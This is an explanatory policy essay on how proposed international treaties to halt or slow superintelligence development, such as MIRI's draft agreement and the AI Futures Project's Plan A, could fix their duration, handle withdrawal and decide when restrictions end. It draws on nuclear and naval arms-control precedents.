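# Timing and Reversibility of International Treaties Restricting Dangerous AI Development

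## What a treaty on dangerous AI would restrict

A treaty on dangerous AI would be an agreement between states to limit or halt work that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. So far such treaties exist only as drafts and proposals. Their proponents mostly fear that humans would lose control of a superintelligence, and many also fear the power it would give to whoever built it first. The recent proposals begin with a deal between the United States and China, because the leading developers are there.

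Nobody knows how much time there is to make a treaty on dangerous AI, and diplomats may well need longer than some forecasts allow. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, gives the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research. He expects superintelligence fairly soon after that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites independent experts whose median dates for the same milestone run from 2028 to 2033.

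Acting early also has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors, cost industry and investors money, and open some routes to authoritarian abuse. If the danger was never going to arise, these sacrifices would be unnecessary. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the premise implausible. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably close, but grants that anyone who disagrees should oppose restrictions of this kind and say so.

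This raises three questions. How could states make such an agreement last, or undo it if it turns out to be a mistake? How widely must governments accept the danger before they will sign? And how long would it take to set up enforcement, and then to respond to a state that cheats?

"Undoing" an agreement can mean two things. Legal reversibility is how easily the restrictions can be lifted, or a member can leave, under the agreement's own rules. Material reversibility is how closely the parties' capabilities after the agreement collapses would match those they had when they signed. A treaty can have high legal reversibility and almost no material reversibility. For example, if any member may leave at short notice, but the members have spent ten years under the treaty filling data centres with chips, the race that follows a collapse will be much faster than the one they stopped.

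### Training, chips and thresholds

A modern AI model consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Developers use an automatic procedure to adjust these weights and improve the model's outputs, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from enormous datasets. In post-training, developers adapt the model, for instance by rewarding it for correct solutions to programming problems. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is a separate activity, called inference.

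Engineers measure AI computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. They usually compare hardware against the H100, an AI chip from the American company NVIDIA. It performs up to 990 trillion FLOP per second, according to the definitions in If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence.

Frontier models need thousands of these chips, so treaty proposals target hardware. Chips are harder to copy and easier to count than code or ideas because they are physical, expensive and specialised, and very few firms can make them. NVIDIA designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, according to MIRI's *Summary* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, May 2026). The largest data centres are also hard to hide, since one can use as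 much electricity as a power plant produces. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). That figure is a forecast by people who want the deal to work, and no government has tested it.

A compute threshold would prohibit anyone from using more than a given number of FLOP to train one AI system. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) look for ways to detect unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training, such as runs above a FLOP threshold. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision was a global cap on training compute, though later proposals go well beyond it.

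The weakness of a threshold is that it limits the compute used in training, not the dangerous capabilities that may result. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Algorithms and data also keep improving, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year, and a fixed cap becomes less restrictive over time.

### The MIRI agreement: halt until it is safe

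MIRI, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a full draft agreement in November 2025 and has revised it since. Under the draft, states would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Runs below these limits but above 10²² FLOP would need approval. The developer would report its code, data and expected FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. An international technical body could pause the run if it found something alarming. Smaller runs would need no approval.

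These limits are low. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. The ban would begin at less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Scher and colleagues estimate that even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model famous for being cheap, used about four times the permitted amount. People could keep using existing models, but developers could no longer train new ones at that scale. The drafters chose low limits because they consider a cap set too high far worse than one set too low, and because algorithms will have improved by the time any agreement takes effect.

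States would also have to move every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. That much hardware cost around $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own it. The cluster limit supports the training limit by making forbidden training runs very slow on any cluster small enough to stay outside those facilities. Sixteen H100s at their full rated speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and longer in practice, since chips rarely reach that speed. But they could perform 10²² in about a week, so someone hiding a cluster just under the limit could carry out smaller runs without reporting them as the agreement requires.

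That calculation assumes today's algorithms. If a new training method needed a hundredth of the compute, the hidden cluster would matter a great deal. The agreement therefore also restricts research on methods that would sharply raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or sharply cut the compute it needs. It also covers research on training spread across many locations, more efficient AI chips, and ways of making them. Some of this work could continue under review, and some would be illegal. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would remain unrestricted. As one precedent, MIRI cites the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone produces it.

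The limits on research look like the hardest part of the agreement to police. Inspectors can count chips, but to monitor research they would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and domestic agencies. The boundary between a medical model and a general one also isn't always obvious.

The United States and China would start the coalition that enforces these restrictions. They would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each has a veto, and other powerful states could join later. The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* site instead proposed a 15-member council that would make most decisions by majority vote. Scher and colleagues prefer the smaller council because it could change the rules faster and because the United States and China already hold most of the power over AI.

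However, they don't think two countries are enough. They estimate that a pause by the US alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. Members would therefore also pressure non-members with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the agreement allows narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence.

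The halt would last until researchers have solved the critical problems of alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue what humans want it to. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades, though a withdrawal article would let members leave sooner. In November 2025, they judged the design technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", but warned that further advances could weaken it.

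### Plan A: slow down, then pause near the top human level

The AI Futures Project released its own proposal, "AI 2040: Plan A", in July 2026. It narrates the years to 2040, assuming that the American government makes good decisions and China behaves as it plausibly would, and has no articles or clauses. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026) aptly describes it as "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty". The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The project gives it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

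Kokotajlo explained its four principles to 80,000 Hours. The first is to buy time by forbidding companies to let AI systems automate AI research at full speed. The second is total research transparency. Companies would publish what they do in data centres that train new models, including the architectures and training methods, but data centres that serve customers would stay private. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) describes this as letting everyone see roughly whatever a company's own researchers can see. The model weights would remain secret.

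The third principle is to spread AI across many companies and countries. This largely follows from the first two, since those behind catch up when the leaders slow down and publish their methods. The fourth is to keep progress physically reversible, by arranging to destroy the compute built after the deal if the deal breaks down.

In the scenario, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the new president makes a deal with China in 2029. All new training then stops for a while as negotiators settle the rules, according to an unofficial *Executive summary* (2026). In the early 2030s training resumes under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise in step. They pause again around 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in nearly every field. The pause stops the models from getting smarter, but companies can still run more and more copies of them, and the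 scenario forecasts explosive economic growth as a result. In 2040, once everyone is confident that the AIs are aligned, governments hand some powers over to them and resume development towards superintelligence. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

The plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment by 2040. Mowshowitz reports that Richard Ngo, who helped critique the drafts, wanted to remove all the dates so that readers wouldn't fixate on 2040.

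### Why the two plans differ

Both plans rely on a verified deal between the United States and China, work by controlling chips, and include a pause. They differ on how capable AI should be when the pause begins. MIRI would stop at about the present level or below. Plan A would continue development beyond that to get expert-level AIs that can work as researchers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that human researchers alone would probably not solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion trustworthy AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed plausibly could in a few years.

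This depends heavily on the word "trustworthy." Nate Soares of MIRI, whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, expects humans who work with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. In his view, probably nobody can reach superintelligence safely with anything like current methods, and people would be tempted to press on regardless. Soares still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future yet written, and thinks trying it might produce the evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down.

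The main argument against starting with a shutdown is that it wouldn't last. Plan A says that even a well-run shutdown would plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race (quoted in the *Executive summary*). It adds that anyone who expects the deal to be stable, and sees little safety benefit in building more capable AIs early on, should prefer the shutdown. The choice therefore depends partly on how long treaties last, and the evidence on that comes from diplomatic history.

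MIRI would also restrict the most dangerous research, whereas Plan A would publish it. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that open publication would help someone find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. An author replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The critic's worry still seems serious, because secret projects can use published methods too. Such projects might have too little compute to exploit them, but *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that this claim rests on plausible but uncertain guesses.

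Neither plan's restrictions would take effect as soon as negotiations end. States first sign the treaty, which settles the text and signals that they intend to join. Each state then ratifies it under its own constitution. In the United States, this normally requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The obligations begin only when the treaty enters into force, under conditions set out in its text. START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, was signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiation and did not enter into force until 1994.

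## How treaties fix their duration and let members leave

Once a treaty is in force, how long it lasts depends partly on a few articles near its end. Drafters can choose a fixed or unlimited term. They can include a withdrawal clause with a notice period, which is the time between when a state announces it will leave and when its obligations end. They can also schedule review conferences, where members assess how the treaty is working, and make the treaty easy or hard to amend.

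A treaty's duration and withdrawal terms determine its legal reversibility. They are less closely tied to its durability, meaning how likely it is to stay in force and keep its effect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, has been in force since 1970 even though it lets a member leave on three months' notice.

### The default rules

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies rules for whatever a treaty's drafters left out. China is a party to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of the convention as customary law.

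Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a state may withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give twelve months' notice. Lawyers still disagree about which treaties imply a right to withdraw by their nature. Helfer (2012) recounts in *Terminating Treaties* that Humphrey Waldock, who reported to the UN commission drafting the convention, wanted disarmament treaties without an exit clause to continue indefinitely. The drafters disagreed about his list of categories and left it out. An AI treaty with no exit clause would therefore probably bind its members indefinitely, but a government that wanted to leave could argue that the treaty implicitly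 allowed withdrawal.

Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. The International Court of Justice has held that this plea should succeed only in exceptional cases. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that it might apply if a non-member gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That seems doubtful, because the signatories could hardly claim not to have foreseen a danger that the proposals discuss at length.

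A departing state must keep complying with the treaty throughout the notice period, and it remains responsible after leaving for any breaches it committed before the period ended. Drafters can also make some duties continue after a state leaves. Helfer notes that many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends.

### Six agreements and how they ended

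The agreements below limited weapons, and most of them tried to limit a technology that was still developing.

| Agreement | Term | How a party could leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on explosives dropped from balloons (1899) | Five years | One year's notice | Lapsed; several major powers refused to join a renewal in 1907 |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936, then open-ended | Two years' notice from any party ended it for all | Japan gave notice in December 1934; the treaty ended in December 1936 |
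| NPT (1968) | 25 years, then a conference to decide | Three months' notice, with reasons | Extended indefinitely in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months' notice, with reasons | The United States gave notice in December 2001; the treaty ended in June 2002 |
| START (1991) | 15 years, renewable five years at a time | Six months' notice, with reasons | Expired in December 2009 |
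| New START (2010) | Ten years, plus an extension of up to five | Three months' notice, with reasons | Extended in 2021; Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

The balloon ban is the closest parallel to AI in one respect, since the delegates were restricting a technology that barely worked yet. It also shows that a short ban on a new technology can expire just as the technology becomes useful. William Crozier, an American officer, argued for the five-year limit. Bombing from balloons was inaccurate in 1899, but he thought better aircraft might one day make it precise enough to shorten wars. By 1907 aircraft had improved, and Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan declined to sign the renewal. Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane over Libya in 1911.

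The Washington treaty limited the size and number of battleships in the five largest navies and provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. Japan gave notice two days before the end of 1934, the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. In 1937 it laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of nearly twice the permitted tonnage. Finke puts Japan's notice at the end of a 24-year period, about a decade too late. The mistake matters because Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to omit a withdrawal clause when no outsider threatens to catch up. Any party could end the Washington treaty for everybody, and Japan did so at the first opportunity.

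In the four nuclear treaties, a state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. This condition is less demanding than it sounds, because the withdrawing state alone decides whether such events have occurred. When President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, he said that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and rogue states.

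North Korea exploited the notice period itself. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended the announcement in June, one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that it needed only one more day. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal, but that did not prevent North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006. (The treaty sets three months' notice; Finke gives six.)

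Five of the six agreements have ended, each on a date or through a procedure set out in its text. The wording influenced when they ended and how much warning everyone had, but it did not cause the endings. The collapse of the Soviet Union, for example, did far more to end the ABM Treaty than Article XV did. New START is a partial exception. It had no provision for suspension, but Russia suspended its participation anyway, so the treaty was formally in force for its last three years but did little of what it was designed to do.

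### Tightening the limits without a new ratification

The members of an AI treaty would have to keep lowering the compute threshold just to offset better algorithms. Battleship limits didn't have this problem to the same degree.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, then after three years a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ when the states signed. That is well above 10²⁵, a level GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. START took more than three years to go from signature to entry into force, and an amendment that took as long would come too late to prevent such a model. MIRI's proposed ban on research into more efficient methods would slow the fall in required compute, but probably not stop it.

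The 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, offers a way around this. To add a new chemical, its members adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. To reduce the permitted amount of a chemical already on the list, they need only an adjustment. If they try and fail to reach consensus on an adjustment, two thirds of those voting can adopt it, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds all members six months after the UN formally notifies them, including those that voted against it.

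The adjustment procedure greatly sped up the phase-out of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the date to 1996. By contrast, the members added a new family of chemicals by amendment in 2016, and the US Senate did not consent to the amendment until 2022.

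A similar division would suit AI. Lowering the 10²⁴ figure would be an adjustment, but covering a kind of training that the drafters never mentioned would need an amendment. MIRI proposes a faster process for cases where delay would endanger security. The agreement's technical body could immediately change the compute thresholds, the size at which members must declare a cluster, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change would hold for 30 days unless the council objected.

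The drawback is that a government agrees to limits it has not yet seen. It will accept that more readily if it knows it can leave.

### Does an easy exit help or hurt?

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Negotiators don't know how other states will behave, or what their own successors will want. If a state can leave an agreement that turns out badly, it risks less by joining. More states are therefore likely to join, and those that do may accept stricter commitments. A lawful way out also gives an unhappy member less reason to stay and cheat.

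The best notice period depends on what members fear. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock, 2020) describes a theory that exit clauses with relatively long notice should do most to counter free-riding, where a state enjoys the benefits of an agreement while others bear the costs. With long notice, each member can still leave but need not worry that its partners will leave suddenly.

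The evidence that exit clauses attract members is mostly about how common the clauses are. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied a random sample of 142 agreements, 60% of which had an exit clause, by Helfer's account. Human rights agreements almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the agreements in the sample were bilateral. The counts also cannot establish that exit clauses attract members, because negotiators may put them into agreements that states would have joined anyway.

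*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period, or 3.5%, had at least one withdrawal. The share was 14% for treaties from the first five years after the Second World War, though these had also had the most time to lose a member. On these figures, withdrawal is uncommon for any one treaty but routine across all of them, with about one every ten days since 1975.

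The objection is that a member can leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes burdensome. Its partners know this, so they invest less in the agreement. Under an AI treaty, a government that expected its rival to leave within a few years would have good reason to keep its best researchers together and its data centres ready. But Helfer warns that if leaving is too hard, states may refuse to sign, or may break the rules in large numbers once compliance becomes more burdensome than they expected.

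Forbidding exit has a poor record too. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, although neither organisation's founding treaty had an exit clause. All of them returned within a few years, and everyone agreed to treat their departures as temporary absences.

The comparison with AI fails on that last pattern. The other members could wait for Indonesia to return without serious harm. If a state left an AI agreement and built a superintelligence it could not control, there would be no agreement left to rejoin. The general research on exit is therefore a decent guide to what would persuade states to sign, but a much weaker one to how much harm a departure would do.

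### What the next American president could undo

The United States can join an international agreement through a treaty sent to the Senate or through an executive agreement, which a president can conclude alone or with authority from an ordinary law. The choice affects how firmly the country is bound, although treaties and executive agreements are equally binding under international law.

A US president can usually leave an international agreement legally, whether or not the Senate approved it. Helfer gives the conventional view that a president may withdraw from a treaty without Congress, as long as the withdrawal complies with international law. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan this way, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him. George W. Bush did the same with the ABM Treaty. Senate approval mainly makes an agreement politically harder for the next president to drop,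 because if 67 senators have voted for it, a good part of both parties has defended it in public.

Without that support, American membership in the Paris Agreement on climate change has changed with the president. Barack Obama joined by executive action in 2016, Donald Trump left, Joe Biden rejoined 107 days after the exit took effect, and Trump left again in 2026. The exit clause delayed the first withdrawal until the day after the 2020 election, because members could not give notice for the first three years and notice then took another year to take effect. A notice period that runs past the next election gives voters a chance to reverse the decision. The nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment with no legal force, and the United States left it in 2018 without a notice period.

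Congress could make an AI agreement harder to leave, as it has done with NATO. Since December 2023, a statute has barred the president from withdrawing from NATO without either the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has ruled on whether the statute is constitutional. Congress could also write the compute limits into domestic law, so that American companies would still be bound by them if the president left the agreement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, calls for legislation of this kind that can survive a change of leadership. Such legislation would not force a hostile administration to enforce the limits vigorously. All of these safeguards also take time and votes, which an administration in a hurry might not have.

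### Leaving on MIRI's terms

Article XV of MIRI's draft begins with standard arms control terms. The agreement has unlimited duration, and a state may leave on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

Unusually, the state must use those twelve months to surrender its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, it remains subject to "protective actions", the agreement's escalating series of sanctions and attacks, if it moves towards superintelligence. MIRI proposes this because the members would hold most of the world's AI hardware, so a state that left with its share would be especially dangerous.

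It is unclear whether MIRI's agreement gives members a real right to leave. A state that withdraws from the NPT keeps its own uranium and the reactors it built. A state that withdrew from MIRI's agreement would no longer face inspections or have to help police others, but it would have fewer chips than when it joined, and the ban would still apply to it in practice.

MIRI's clause has milder precedents. Investment treaties can bind a state for years after it leaves. Under the Geneva Conventions, a state that withdraws during a war remains bound until peace returns. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged countries that sell nuclear equipment to demand its return if the buyer leaves the NPT. MIRI's clause goes further because it covers hardware that the state bought or built itself and backs the demand with possible military force. *If Anyone Builds It* describes its own version as an illustration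 written by people who are not well-versed in international law.

The clause would work best against small members. If the United States or China decided to leave to race ahead on AI, it would be unlikely to spend its last year as a member dismantling its data centres. Its refusal would at least be an open breach, which might help the other side act in time. But the clause could also keep hesitant states from joining. MIRI could reply that the right to leave and build superintelligence is worthless if superintelligence kills everyone. That is a sound reply to a government that already accepts the danger, but a government that puts the chance of that outcome at ten per cent will still want to know how it would get its chips back.

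### Finke's four months

In a July 2026 paper, Finke starts from the opposite worry, that members might be stuck in the agreement while an outsider overtakes them. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on training compute and that some weaker states have not.

Finke imagines that one of those outsiders, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The members should be able to leave before it catches up. The fastest current plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows twelve months for construction, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice. This is shorter than usual but not extreme, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in the 86 agreements from Koremenos and Nau's sample that Finke uses for comparison.

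Finke's derivation is clear enough to check, but it depends heavily on the height of the cap. Finke assumes a cap at roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. MIRI's cap is far lower, at 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform that many in about a month, and housing them would not require a gigawatt facility. An outsider could therefore reach MIRI's cap within weeks, and four months would be too slow for Finke's purpose. Finke acknowledges that construction times could shorten if the cap restricted smaller data centres, and that the argument assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up.

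Short notice also gives the remaining members less time to respond. If China announced that it was leaving, the United States would have four months to respond under Finke's clause and twelve under MIRI's. The right notice period therefore depends on whether the greater threat is a less advanced country outside the treaty or a superpower that leaves it. At present a departing superpower looks like the far greater threat, because the United States and China have most of the chips and the leading developers. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider posed a realistic threat, and would have the agreement expire after five years unless the parties extended it or agreed on conditions for relaxing it.

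### States that never join

An exit clause has no effect on a state that never joined the treaty. A treaty creates no obligations for non-member states without their consent, and the UN Charter forbids attacking them except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. MIRI admits that a single reckless project outside the agreement could cancel out everyone else's restraint. It also warns that researchers could move to non-member states, members could secretly place forbidden work there, and companies free of the restrictions could undercut those that comply.

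MIRI argues that a coalition can succeed without the whole world if it controls the chip supply. Non-members could not buy advanced chips or the machines that make them, and the chips they already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members would bar their own citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere, and would keep foreign AI services out of their markets. States that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poor states would get help with their costs. A state that still tried to build superintelligence would face the protective actions.

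The chip supply is the strongest part of this argument. A determined country can learn to enrich uranium by itself, but no country outside the existing supply chain has come close to making the most advanced chips, and even China is struggling to reproduce the whole chain. The historical comparisons are less reassuring. MIRI cites the crippling sanctions on North Korea as an example of how to treat a country that defies the rules, yet North Korea built its weapons anyway. MIRI also wants its agreement to be at least as widely accepted as the NPT, which has about 190 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty, and all three are believed to have nuclear weapons. The world has survived this, but MIRI thinks it would not survive one uncontrolled superintelligence.

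Much therefore depends on how long the hardware advantage would last. MIRI thinks outsiders would need many years of research to overcome it with better algorithms. It also says the agreement becomes harder to enforce the longer states wait to start it.

### How long an AI agreement might last

Plan A estimates about even odds that an international slowdown would break down or seriously deteriorate within ten years; Friedman quotes the figure as 48%. This is a forecaster's judgement, which one co-author explains in a supplement on how such deals decline. It cannot rest on a direct track record, because no state has signed an agreement like this.

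The estimate is more pessimistic than the arms control record in the table, where none of the five treaties after the balloon ban ended within ten years of entering into force. But those treaties all took effect, and many never do. For example, SALT II, another limit on nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, never entered into force. AI may also shift the balance of power faster than missiles did.

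A 48% chance of failure over ten years corresponds to a risk of a little over 6% a year, if the risk stays constant. At that rate, Plan A's deal, which has to hold from 2029 to 2040, would have roughly an even chance of lasting. Scher and colleagues expect that MIRI's halt could last for decades, and at the same annual risk it would have about a one in seven chance of surviving thirty years. In reality, the risk would change over time. It might fall as inspectors and officials got used to the agreement, or rise as the original alarm faded.

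Which member leaves would also matter. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that one ordinary departure is no cause for alarm, but that several close together can hasten an organisation's end. A dominant member's exit could do the same, or push the others into reforms to win that member back. An agreement built around the United States and China would have two dominant members, and would probably not survive if either left.

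Friedman thinks the whole approach puts too much faith in monitoring. Inspectors can establish whether a state is breaking the rules, but they cannot give it a reason to keep accepting them once its leaders, technology and relative power have changed. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, concessions each side can take back, and withdrawal periods. Scher and colleagues also plan to reach their full agreement in stages, but the last stage is a halt that a member can leave only by giving up its chips.

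## Deciding when the restrictions should end

A withdrawal clause covers a member that wants to leave while the others still need the agreement. Members also need a way to recognise when the agreement has achieved its purpose and can end for everybody. Finke separates these two situations and argues that drafters should make the agreement more likely to end through success than through withdrawal.

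Restrictions based on a compute threshold can be lifted gradually. The members could raise the cap from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁵, see what developers do with the extra compute, and later raise it again. A relaxation condition determines when the restrictions loosen in this way, while a termination condition determines when they end permanently. Relaxation can have nearly the same effect as termination, because a cap too high for anyone to reach doesn't restrict anyone.

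Finke looked for termination conditions in START, the NPT, the ABM Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None of them contains a test for whether its purpose has been achieved. They set dates or rules for early withdrawal. Some of them had little need for such a test. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, never want biological weapons back, so they don't have to decide when to allow them again. Most people who propose an AI agreement do want very advanced AI eventually, so they will have to write a kind of clause that has almost no precedent.

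### Four criteria

Finke judges possible conditions by their accuracy, verifiability, respect for sovereignty, and precedent.

An accurate condition for ending the restrictions is met once the danger has passed, and not before. To write one, the parties must agree on what they fear. A government that mainly fears engineered pandemics will want different evidence from one that mainly fears mass unemployment or a rogue AI. Companies that stand to profit from ending the restrictions would work hard to satisfy the condition's wording, whether or not their systems were safe. Anyone who wanted to keep the restrictions could work just as hard to stop the condition from ever being met.

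A condition for ending the restrictions is verifiable if it is clear whether the condition has been met and every party trusts the evidence. Finke expects verifiability to conflict with accuracy, because progress in research and in society's resilience is hard to measure. The inspections that verify the restrictions may not help much, since counting chips doesn't show whether an alignment method works.

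Sovereignty here means the freedom each state keeps to act on its own view of AI, and that view may change faster than its views on most other subjects. A government that feels trapped by a treaty is more likely to cheat. Precedent matters because governments may trust a type of condition that has worked before.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but also expect AI to make them much richer. The expected wealth makes accuracy more important, because every year of unnecessary restriction would be expensive.

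### Seven candidates

Finke then rates seven types of condition. The ratings are one researcher's judgement and do not come from a scoring method, but the reasons behind them are useful.

| Condition for loosening or ending the restrictions | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed term expires | Low | High | Medium | High |
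| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Preparedness has improved enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The parties specify a condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

An agreement with no condition could still end, because the parties to any treaty may end it if they all consent. Their consent would be some evidence that the danger had passed. But the agreement might also outlive the danger if one party held out. The UN Charter is an example of a treaty without a termination condition. (In the text, Finke calls the precedent for this option low, against "medium" in the table.)

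A fixed term is simple and familiar, but its end date doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend its last years preparing to scale up as soon as it did. The members might then have to restrict those preparations too, which would be harder to enforce. Lobbyists could also time their campaigns to the renewal vote.

The clause on extraordinary events is the standard withdrawal clause. It protects sovereignty well, but it lets one member leave without any finding on whether AI has become safe.

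Counting incidents is possible because people would keep using existing AI systems under the agreement. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. However, a good record with today's systems is weak evidence of how safe stronger ones would be. Someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could also cause incidents on purpose. The "high" rating for verifiability seems generous, since Finke concedes that it may be unclear whether to attribute an incident to the AI, its user, its owner or its manufacturer.

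One possible condition for ending the restrictions is the creation of a joint global project, which would replace competing companies with a single developer that could be careful without falling behind rivals. Everyone could see whether the project existed. However, states have perhaps never cooperated on that scale, and the project might become powerful enough to worry any one of them, so the condition might never be met. If the condition required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the restrictions in force by staying out. The project's managers would still have to decide when further development was safe.

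Preparedness gets the highest rating for accuracy because it addresses the danger directly. It covers research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with its effects, such as stronger cyberattacks. But preparedness is hard to measure. The parties could appoint a council of experts and ask how likely human extinction would be over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. As Finke words this test, the agreement would end if it substantially lowered that likelihood, which must be the reverse of what Finke intends. Even with the wording corrected, a government might weigh the risks differently from the council and resent being overruled.

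The council could instead judge narrower technical questions. One would be whether anyone has built a useful AI system and proved mathematically that it meets its safety requirements, though many developers think this isn't achievable. Another would be whether researchers can fully explain a capable model's outputs in concepts humans understand. Nobody has yet turned either idea into a precise, agreed test.

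Practical tests are easier to run, but they can mislead. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Members who had relaxed their restrictions after the private trial would have done so too early.

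Finke also suggests that each state could submit a plan for how it would handle advanced AI. It would be easy to verify whether each state had submitted a plan, but many might submit late. Members of the Paris Agreement were due to report on their emission targets in February 2025, and only 57 of 194 had done so by September. If the restrictions could be relaxed only after every state had submitted a plan, any state could delay this by missing the deadline.

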